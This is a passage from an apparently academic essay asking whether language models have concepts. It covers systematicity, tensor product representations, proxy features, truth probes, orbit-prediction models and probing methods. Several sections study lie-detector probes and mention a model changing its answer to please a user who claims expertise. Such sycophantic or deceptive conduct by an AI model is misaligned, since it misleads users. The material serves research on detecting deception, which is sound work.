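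Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish such possibilities. Word statistics sometimes differ from facts about capitals. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Better performance would mean predicting more probable words for a model trained only on text, and giving more accurate answers for one trained on human ratings.

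Existing experiments provide some of the evidence needed. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to activations that would have produced "China" produced "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. The model's answers therefore depended on a relation between activations that corresponds to the relation between countries and their capitals. Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed two models' activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. Williams objects that they did not compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the match to word statistics. Chen and colleagues also scored the answers for truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

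### Whether a job is enough

Even a state that passes all these tests may not be a concept. The LSTM uses its state for grammatical number to choose a verb, but there is no sign that the network could think about plurality. Yetman leaves open whether language models' representations are concepts. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an intermediate possibility, tacit knowledge. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some internal structure causes it to behave as the rule describes without looking the rule up in an explicit store.

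Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A rich definition would require working memory, control of attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A much less demanding one might require only that a representation can combine with others for any purpose. Even that definition requires more than having a job, because a state could do one job perfectly without being able to combine with anything.

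## The view that concepts must recombine freely

Many philosophers expect more of a concept than a reliable response. A lamp might detect cows perfectly by lighting up whenever one stands in front of it, but people who relied on it without knowing what follows from being a cow could only sort things into two groups. Queloz uses a detector of this kind to make the point in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*. On the most demanding view, a concept is a reusable part of thoughts, and anyone who has it can combine it with their other concepts.

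### The Generality Constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave this demand its standard form, the Generality Constraint, in 1982. The thought that John is happy has something in common with the thought that Harry is happy, and something else in common with the thought that John is sad. Evans concluded that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they can conceive of. The usual version of the constraint also lets the subject vary, so someone with concepts of ten animals and ten properties should be able to think all 100 combinations.

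The motivation for this view is clearest in an extreme case that Queloz adapts from the philosopher Andy Clark. A robot says "The cat is on the mat" whenever it is shown a cat on a mat, and can do nothing else. It is hard to say that the robot has even this one thought, because nothing in it separates a part about the cat from a part about the mat, and it could just as well respond with a single sound such as "Ping".

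Philosophers disagree about how many combinations the constraint covers. Evans restricted it, but others would extend it even to absurd sentences like "Caesar is a prime number", since people can still draw conclusions from them, such as that a prime number crossed the Rubicon. Dickie's *The generality of particular thought* (2010) argues for a weaker version that requires only a reasonable range of combinations. *Varieties of the generality constraint* distinguishes two uses of the constraint. Evans meant it to limit theories of human thought, while later writers have also used it to test whether a creature thinks in concepts at all. A network could easily pass one version of that test and fail another.

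### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They pointed out that nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John, and they called this property of thought systematicity. A traveller who memorized a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a kind of gap that native speakers never have.

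They explain this by saying that the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can build the other. They expect the same of animals without language. They would bet that no animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but not the one in which the triangle is larger.

Neural networks of the 1980s adjusted their connections to fit the statistics of their training data. Such a network might learn to pass from "A and B" to "A", but only because the two states had often occurred together, not because one was part of the other. Adding a feature for "John as the one who loves" and another for "the girl as the one loved" does not help. If these features are atomic, meaning they have no parts, then "John as the one who loves" is no more closely related to "John as the one loved" than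 it is to "has a handle".

Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore present connectionists, who think the mind is a neural network, with a dilemma. Either the network lacks structured representations and can't explain systematicity, or it has them and can explain systematicity only by implementing a symbol system, which builds expressions from reusable parts and processes them according to how those parts are arranged. In the second case, psychological explanations would refer to the symbols, and the network would be like the circuitry that runs a program.

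Both sides accepted that a network could be systematic. The complaint was that someone could just as well build a network that handled "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", so the theory that minds are networks does not explain why minds never have such gaps. Fodor took the absence of gaps to be an empirical fact and allowed that a mind with them was conceivable, though strange. On Evans's view such a mind is inconceivable, because a network that could make nothing of "the girl loves John" would not have grasped "John loves the girl" either, even if it seemed to.

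### Two replies

One reply is that human thought is only partly systematic. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which follow the rules of English but defeat most readers. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that such sentences overload memory, and that people easily follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". That is a good answer, but it relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which defenders of networks can also use when a network fails on an unusual combination, provided they can say what interfered.

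This reply affects how to judge a 2023 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. They trained a transformer on many small artificial languages so that it learned to infer the rules of a new one from a few examples. Millière and Buckner report that it was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions of a word than appeared in its training data. Humanlike mistakes are a success if the aim is to reproduce what people do, but they count against the network if the aim is the guaranteed competence of a symbol system.

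The other reply is that networks can have structure without displaying it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assume connectionists do without structured representations, when several had already tried to build them into networks. Budding makes a related argument, that current language models can meet causal systematicity, one of the conditions in Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. It requires, roughly, that the same internal structure be responsible for all the cases a rule covers. Davies thought that networks could not meet his conditions.

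According to this second reply, the parts of a thought don't have to be laid out side by side like words on a page, as long as the network can process them separately. Its defenders still have to explain how a single list of numbers could contain separate parts in a definite arrangement.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up one vector for each concept in it, with (1, 2) for "cats" and (3, 1) for "dogs". These two vectors add up to (4, 3) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and "chase" contributes the same amount to each sentence. The sum therefore records which concepts are present but not which animal is chasing. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use this pair of sentences to illustrate the binding problem, which is how a network ties each element to its position.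 The same problem arises for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed a solution in 1990 called the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, which are the elements, each paired with a role, which is the element's position. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" has the role of object. McCoy and colleagues use this version of the formula:

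$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector for filler *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a table. The sum adds these tables entry by entry. *W* is a matrix of weights that turns the total into a vector of the length the network uses, *b* is a fixed vector added at the end, and *E* is the result.

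Let the role of subject be (1, 1) and the role of object be (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. "Cats chase dogs" then gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{bmatrix}$$

and "dogs chase cats" gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

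The first column is the old sum, (4, 3), in both cases, but the second column differs and so distinguishes the two sentences. We can recover the subject from the first total by multiplying each row by the subject's role, adding the products, and halving the result. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which form the vector (1, 2) for "cats". The same steps on the second total give (3, 1), or "dogs".

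The first total, read row by row, is the list (4, −2, 3, 1). If *W* doubles each number and *b* is (1, 1, 1, 1), the final vector is (9, −3, 7, 3). Nobody would recognize a sentence in those four numbers, but a network could easily undo the doubling and the shift.

### Putting the formula in place of the network's own vectors

Smolensky offered the formula as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn something like it through training. They first chose which roles to look for, then fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to match the formula's output to a network's activations as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced the activations with the formula's output and ran the rest of the network. If the answers stay correct, the formula has captured the information that the rest of the network uses.

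They began with small networks of four kinds, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, average accuracy was at least 97% in every case. When all the letters had the same role, so that the formula recorded only which letters were present, accuracy was low. A scheme that identified each letter's position by its neighbours also did worse, although it had 729 roles instead of 21, so the successful scheme's accuracy was not due only to having more numbers to adjust.

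The researchers next studied seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the words of a list or sentence from the vector for the full stop at its end. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network reconstructed the words perfectly from both the real vectors and the formula's. This is evidence that the full stop's vector has the structure, but not that the language models use it, because only the added network was shown to work with the formula's vectors.

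The test of use covered only one of the seven models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b (2025), on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of a short program, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The researchers replaced the model's vectors at every layer for all the text that varied between problems. They assumed that each word's vector encodes that word and all the earlier ones, with roles such as "adjective describing the object". Average accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

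### Editing one part

If a representation is a sum of filler-role pairs, we should be able to swap one pair for another. McCoy and colleagues took GPT-OSS's own activations for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as the object's adjective, and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective this way worked 98% of the time in the present-tense task.

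Changing a filler also worked. For example, the answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14, and an edit that replaces the 3 with an 8 should change the model's answer to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 attempts at each, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing only the vectors of the word being changed worked nearly as well for fillers, but much worse for roles. The model apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and spreads information about sentence structure over many words.

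An edit that moves "polite" might change only its place in the word order, without touching the grammar. To check, the researchers compared two changes:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

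Both move "popular" from fifth word to eighth, but between different grammatical roles. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other. With sentences like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the mismatched one at most 7%. With relative clauses ("the miner who the professor stops"), the mismatched edit worked up to 61% of the time, so both word order and grammar seem to matter there.

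### Combinations the formula has not seen

All these results are compatible with the atomic features that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. The formula can give every pairing, such as "cats as subject", a vector unrelated to the others if its filler and role vectors have enough dimensions. Subtracting one such vector and adding another would still edit the sentence.

McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula again without certain pairs. For example, they might leave out the letter C in third place. If a network builds its vector for that pair from something for C and something for third place, the formula can predict the vector from C in other places and other letters in third place. It can't do this if the network has a separate, unrelated vector for each pair.

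The baseline is deliberately generous to chance. Suppose an input contains *n* withheld pairs, and the formula can identify all the fillers and place all the familiar ones. It must then guess how to arrange the remaining *n* fillers in the remaining *n* places. There are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 arrangements, and only one is correct, so the chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

This is 1/2 for two withheld pairs, 1/6 for three and 1/24, or about 4%, for four. With more withheld pairs, the formula did much better than this for nearly all the networks, including GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks.

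Arithmetic was the exception. While tuning the method, the researchers got 43% on arithmetic problems with two withheld pairs, below the 50% baseline. Yet edits to arithmetic problems had worked very well, so successful edits alone don't show that a model composes its representations from reusable parts.

The researchers also tried the method on two networks they had built themselves. One combined fillers with roles, and the other assigned a random vector to each pair. The formula fitted both networks on familiar pairs, but only the first on withheld pairs. In three of the language models, the method got every input with five withheld pairs wrong until the researchers added a penalty that discouraged the formula from using more dimensions than it needed. Accuracy then rose to between 86% and 90%. The formula's failure on the random vectors makes it unlikely that the penalty creates structure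 where there is none.

These pairs were withheld only from the formula, and the networks had trained on them as usual. The results therefore bear on how a network builds its representations of combinations it has already had the chance to learn, not on whether it could learn to handle new ones.

### Systematic, but with no guarantee

These experiments are good evidence against the first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Networks can acquire structured representations without being designed to have them, and GPT-OSS depends on such representations in at least some tasks. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a network has merely implemented a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's view that networks only approximate one. They note that their edits sometimes failed, though an imperfect formula could also cause failures. They also report that the added network correctly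 reconstructed 71% of longer sentences from GPT-OSS's real full-stop vectors, but 96% from the formula's vectors. This fits their view because it suggests that the formula gives a cleaner version of the same structure. But the formula starts from the sentence's actual words, so it may also restore information that the real vector had lost.

When McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, a formula that ignored order described the networks fairly well. Networks learned structure when it helped with the task. This explains why a network trained on human language would become systematic, but it does not meet the demand for a guarantee that every network must. It also does not explain why people are systematic.

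The Generality Constraint concerns what a thinker could think, including combinations it has never met. Any current chatbot can discuss both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", but it has read many sentences of both kinds, so this doesn't show that it can handle new combinations. Researchers therefore use small artificial training sets in which, for example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. In a 2020 study, networks trained this way often made errors when "hedgehog" was the object. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but fail almost completely on new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Later work attributes part of this failure to quirks in the answer format of the tests, and removing those quirks improved performance. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network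 might develop structured representations only for combinations it has encountered. Such a network would represent those combinations systematically but still fail the constraint.

The researchers also specified which word was the subject and which adjective belonged to the object, so their method does not explain how GPT-OSS determines this. A successful scheme may also contain more detail than the network uses, so it does not identify the network's own roles. Other studies that Millière and Buckner cited found that language models bind an entity to its attributes by adding a shared abstract label to their vectors, which may be a different mechanism.

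The main gap between these results and a theory of concepts comes from the choice of tasks. A short program could do all six perfectly. The nouns in the simple sentences were occupations, chosen so that any one could sensibly help any other, and the fillers were words. Moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists shows that the model keeps track of which noun the word describes, but not that it has a concept of politeness.

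Many ordinary combinations, like "pet fish", also require knowledge of the things combined. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss "good", which contributes differently to "good book", "good rest" and "good fight". They suggest it means something like "answering to the relevant interest", so a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed. This definition can give "good" the same role in all three phrases, but understanding them also requires knowing what people want from books, rests and fights. Nobody has yet tested whether a model combines that knowledge with a reusable state for "good" or has learned each phrase separately.

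## Does a feature track the property or a proxy?

A state that cows trigger may also be triggered by horses at dusk. Philosophers ask why such a state should mean "cow" rather than "cow or horse at dusk", which they call the disjunction problem. Fred Dretske discussed it in the early 1980s, and Jerry Fodor made it famous.

Functional accounts explain a state's content by its function, but that function can be ambiguous too. The evolutionary history of the fly-catching frog is consistent with its eye having been selected for locating flies or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, for locating black spots, which also gets the frog fed.

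Fodor published his own answer in 1987, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. His answer depends on what would happen if each link broke. If cows stopped triggering the state, horses at dusk would stop too, because they trigger it only by looking like cows. But someone who learns to recognize horses in poor light can still recognize cows. The link to horses depends on the link to cows and not the other way round, so the state means "cow". In a grass detector, cows trigger the state only because grass does, so it means "grass". Philosophers dispute whether this works in general, but it suggests a practical method of finding or creating cases where cows appear without grass, or grass without cows.

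### Equal scores from different detectors

Suppose that 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of other animals do not. A direction that encodes only grass then has an accuracy as a cow detector of

$$0.95 \times P(\text{cow}) + 0.95 \times P(\text{not cow}) = 0.95$$

whatever the proportion of cows. If half the pictures show cows and the background is independent of the animal, its accuracy falls to 50%. If the association reverses, so that 95% of cows are off the grass and 95% of other animals are on it, accuracy falls to 5%.

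Compare this with a detector that responds to the animal itself but errs on 5% of pictures, regardless of background:

| Pictures | Grass detector | Imperfect cow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 95% |
| Animal and background independent | 50% | 95% |
| Association reversed | 5% | 95% |

Among 1,000 ordinary pictures, about 50 show a cow off the grass or another animal on it. The grass detector gets all 50 wrong, and the cow detector gets about 47 of them right. Scoring those 50 separately distinguishes the detectors better than adding thousands of ordinary pictures to the test. A score far below 50% on them is also more informative than a score of 50%. A detector that scores 50% may have no useful cue, but one that scores 5% is responding consistently to a cue that predicts the wrong answer in these pictures.

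According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), image classifiers tend to learn the easiest features that are enough to get the labels right, whether or not those features belong to the object. Geirhos and colleagues called the general pattern shortcut learning. In an extreme case from 2020, researchers added noise to photographs, designed to make the training error small. Networks trained on these photographs did terribly on ordinary pictures, apparently because they had learned the noise. Newer image models can still rely on context, though to very different degrees.

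### Truth and the things that go with it

Researchers have studied this question most for truth. A probe that could read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true might serve as a lie detector. But true statements also tend to be likely, widely believed and easy to check, so the probe could be tracking one of these proxies instead.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes labelled 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, although they had not been trained on that subject. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%. Training on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The 37%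 to 41% accuracy resembles the result for the reversed pictures of cows. A probe might, for instance, respond to how strongly "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated, which stays the same when "not" reverses the truth of the statement.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe's outputs for the two are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimizes

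$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when one of the outputs is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. But a probe that outputs 0.97 for every affirmative sentence and 0.03 for every negated one has a loss of only 0.0009, even though it has learned nothing about truth. In LLaMA's last layer, the probe's outputs averaged 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

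Better data could rule out that solution, but others would remain. The probabilities that a statement is and is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1, so logical consistency cannot single out truth. Labels don't fully solve the problem either, because researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial statements, and nearly all the true ones are also easy to verify and commonly believed.

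In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to separate truth from likelihood. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. This probe did well on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth and likelihood were correlated, but worse than chance on some statements where they diverged. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers labelled more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. These results are good evidence that the models encode something closer to truth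 than likelihood is.

Marks and Tegmark then had the models label Spanish statements as true or false, and moved the activations along various directions to change the answer. They measured the effect on false statements by

$$\frac{d_{\text{changed}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}}$$

where *d* is the average probability of answering "true" minus that of answering "false". If *d* is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, an intervention that raises it from −0.6 to 0.42 scores 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. A score of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. The same measure works in reverse for true statements.

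| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth direction worked better, but the likelihood direction also had a large effect. The Spanish statements were poorly suited to telling the two apart because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in that set. The probes' accuracy on negated statements is better evidence here than the interventions are.

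### Newer tests of truth probes

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that probes have trouble with negation because of weaker models, not because of the probes themselves. Probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

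A probe can also track a proxy in one layer while something closer to truth is available in another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes on layers 4 to 10 ranked affirmative statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, ranking nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. Probes on the middle layers handled both kinds.

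Even in later layers, probes trained on simple facts did badly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction from the one that worked for lists of two.

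In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statements, including scientific facts, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. They did equally badly on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, which makes falsehoods the expected response. A probe trained under that instruction scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

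A probe trained on all the data sets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. But they also suggest that the general direction may combine narrower ones, each specific to one kind of statement. To find out, researchers would have to keep testing the probe on kinds of lying it wasn't trained on.

The most pointed tests come from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They built three sets of examples, each of which reverses the usual relation between truth and a possible proxy:

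- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model comes to expect another wrong answer.
- **A character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

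Eight earlier probes each failed at least one of these tests, but a new probe passed all three. Its training data included correct answers that broke instructions, so passing the compliance test is less impressive than passing the other two.

Some evidence suggests that the truth direction does not simply track whether anyone believed a claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 paper, compared false claims that people accepted in some past era with false claims that they did not. The direction separating the two was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. According to the paper, its truth probes may still track coherence or likelihood.

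Encoding something like truth can help a model predict text, because accurate statements tend to occur near other accurate statements, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. The small transformer they trained first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

This explanation suggests another proxy, namely whether the text comes from a reliable kind of writer. Von Klinski and colleagues tested something close to this by having the same character, such as a flat-earther, give both true and false answers. Many earlier probes failed this test, as expected if they were responding partly to the speaker.

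### Predicting orbits without finding the force

The proxy problem also arises for whole systems of concepts, such as those of Newton's physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and on the distance *r* between them:

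$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the transformer had learned something like Newton's law, it should adapt easily to predicting forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the true forces, but its predictions were poor. They then used a program to find the formula that best described the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19*m*₁. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The nonsensical formulas show that the transformer's predictions followed no sensible law, though they need not correspond to anything inside it.

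This was one application of what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine how to treat new ones, so the way a model generalizes from them reveals which cases it treats as alike. The board game Othello gives a simple illustration, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a model further on a few labelled sequences, and looked at its labels for others. Over many such assignments, they measured

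$$R = P(\text{same label} \mid \text{same board}), \qquad D = P(\text{different labels} \mid \text{different boards})$$

A model that answers 0 to everything has a perfect *R* but a *D* of zero. A model that generalizes from the board should score well on both. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for *R* and 0.62 for *D*, while one without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet about 90% of the trained model's preferred moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. The set of legal moves is a proxy for the board, and a model needs only that set to predict which moves can come next.

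Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the test of the planetary model was unfair because of how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. These tokens started with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

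Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make the models robust. They used *R*², where 1 is perfect, to measure how well probes could read various quantities from the models. When a model could use 100 past positions, *R*² was about 0.998 for the ellipse's dimensions and about 0.9 for the forces. When it could use only two, *R*² was 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse's dimensions.

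The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

$$\text{next position} \approx 2 \times \text{current} - \text{previous} + \text{acceleration} \times (\Delta t)^2$$

so a model that sees only two positions has to compute something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The experiment refutes the idea that transformers cannot learn Newton's quantities. But the models that saw more positions relied less on those quantities, as far as the probes could tell, and predicted orbits better. That supports Vafa and colleagues' main point, that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law.

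The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and the training data fit Kepler's laws as well as Newton's. A planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer had little information about the mass, while the comparison model received it directly. This difference could explain the transformer's errors in the size of the force, but not its failure to find that force weakens with distance.

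The test may also measure what a model learns easily rather than everything it contains, since further training might fail to use a state the model already has. This may not matter to someone who thinks of concepts as abilities, because a concept of force that doesn't help predict forces is hardly an ability. For someone who thinks of concepts as internal representations, a failed test leaves open whether the model has the concept.

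### How many separated cases are enough

If a proxy differs from the property in 1% of cases, the chance that *n* random cases all miss the difference is 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for 300 cases. A few hundred random cases will usually expose such a proxy if researchers look at each error. But more pictures do not help if cows and grass always appear together in them, so the variety of cases matters more than their number. For example, testing the early truth probes on negated statements revealed more than testing them on thousands of additional affirmative statements would have.

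No finite set of tests can exclude every proxy. The ones worth excluding are those that a model could easily compute and that usually accompanied the property in its training data. For cows these include grass, and for truth they include likelihood and what the speaker believes. A probe that passes every existing test might still track the property "true and unlike anything that researchers will test next year", but that is a poor reason to doubt the probe, because such a property is more complicated than truth and would have been no more useful in training. Passing a test for a proxy that nobody considered when building the probe is especially good evidence that it tracks the property itself.

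The same problem arises with people's concepts. Geirhos and colleagues note that psychologists find similar shortcuts in animals, and educators find them in students. Nobody has tested a farmer's concept of a cow against every possible lookalike, and a good enough replica would probably fool most farmers. We still credit farmers with the concept, partly because they correct themselves. A farmer who mistakes a horse for a cow at dusk stops thinking of it as a cow after learning what it was, even though it looks the same.

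Researchers could try this on a model that takes both pictures and text, by giving it the picture of the horse at dusk with a caption that identifies the animal. The caption should weaken a state that means "cow" but not one that means "cow or horse at dusk".

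## Does the model use what can be read from it?

A probe that has passed every test for proxies may still be reading information that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe may have learned the task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and uses that label wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its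 label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 units can memorize almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of this size scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

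A control task can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a word's identity is often enough to predict its part of speech.

The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes it harder to use. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it got 74% on random labels, although another test in the paper had indicated that it was selective. Results can be cleaner in small models. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a count was odd or even were right at least 99.9% of the time. Control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%, so the accuracy of the odd-or-even probes clearly did not come from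 the probes alone.

### Erasing a property

Harding's test for whether a model uses information about a property is erasure. Researchers remove that information from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at a task that requires it.

Suppose a linear probe reads grammatical number along a direction *u* of length 1. To erase what it reads, researchers subtract the part of the activation vector *h* that lies along *u*:

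$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 0), the score along *u* is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose score along *u* is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. Researchers might still be able to read number along a different direction, so they train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this to BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia. In a sentence like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". The researchers erased number from one of BERT's 12 layers at a time, either at the subject ("boy") or at the position of the hidden verb. The table shows how far BERT's accuracy fell, in percentage points.

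| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
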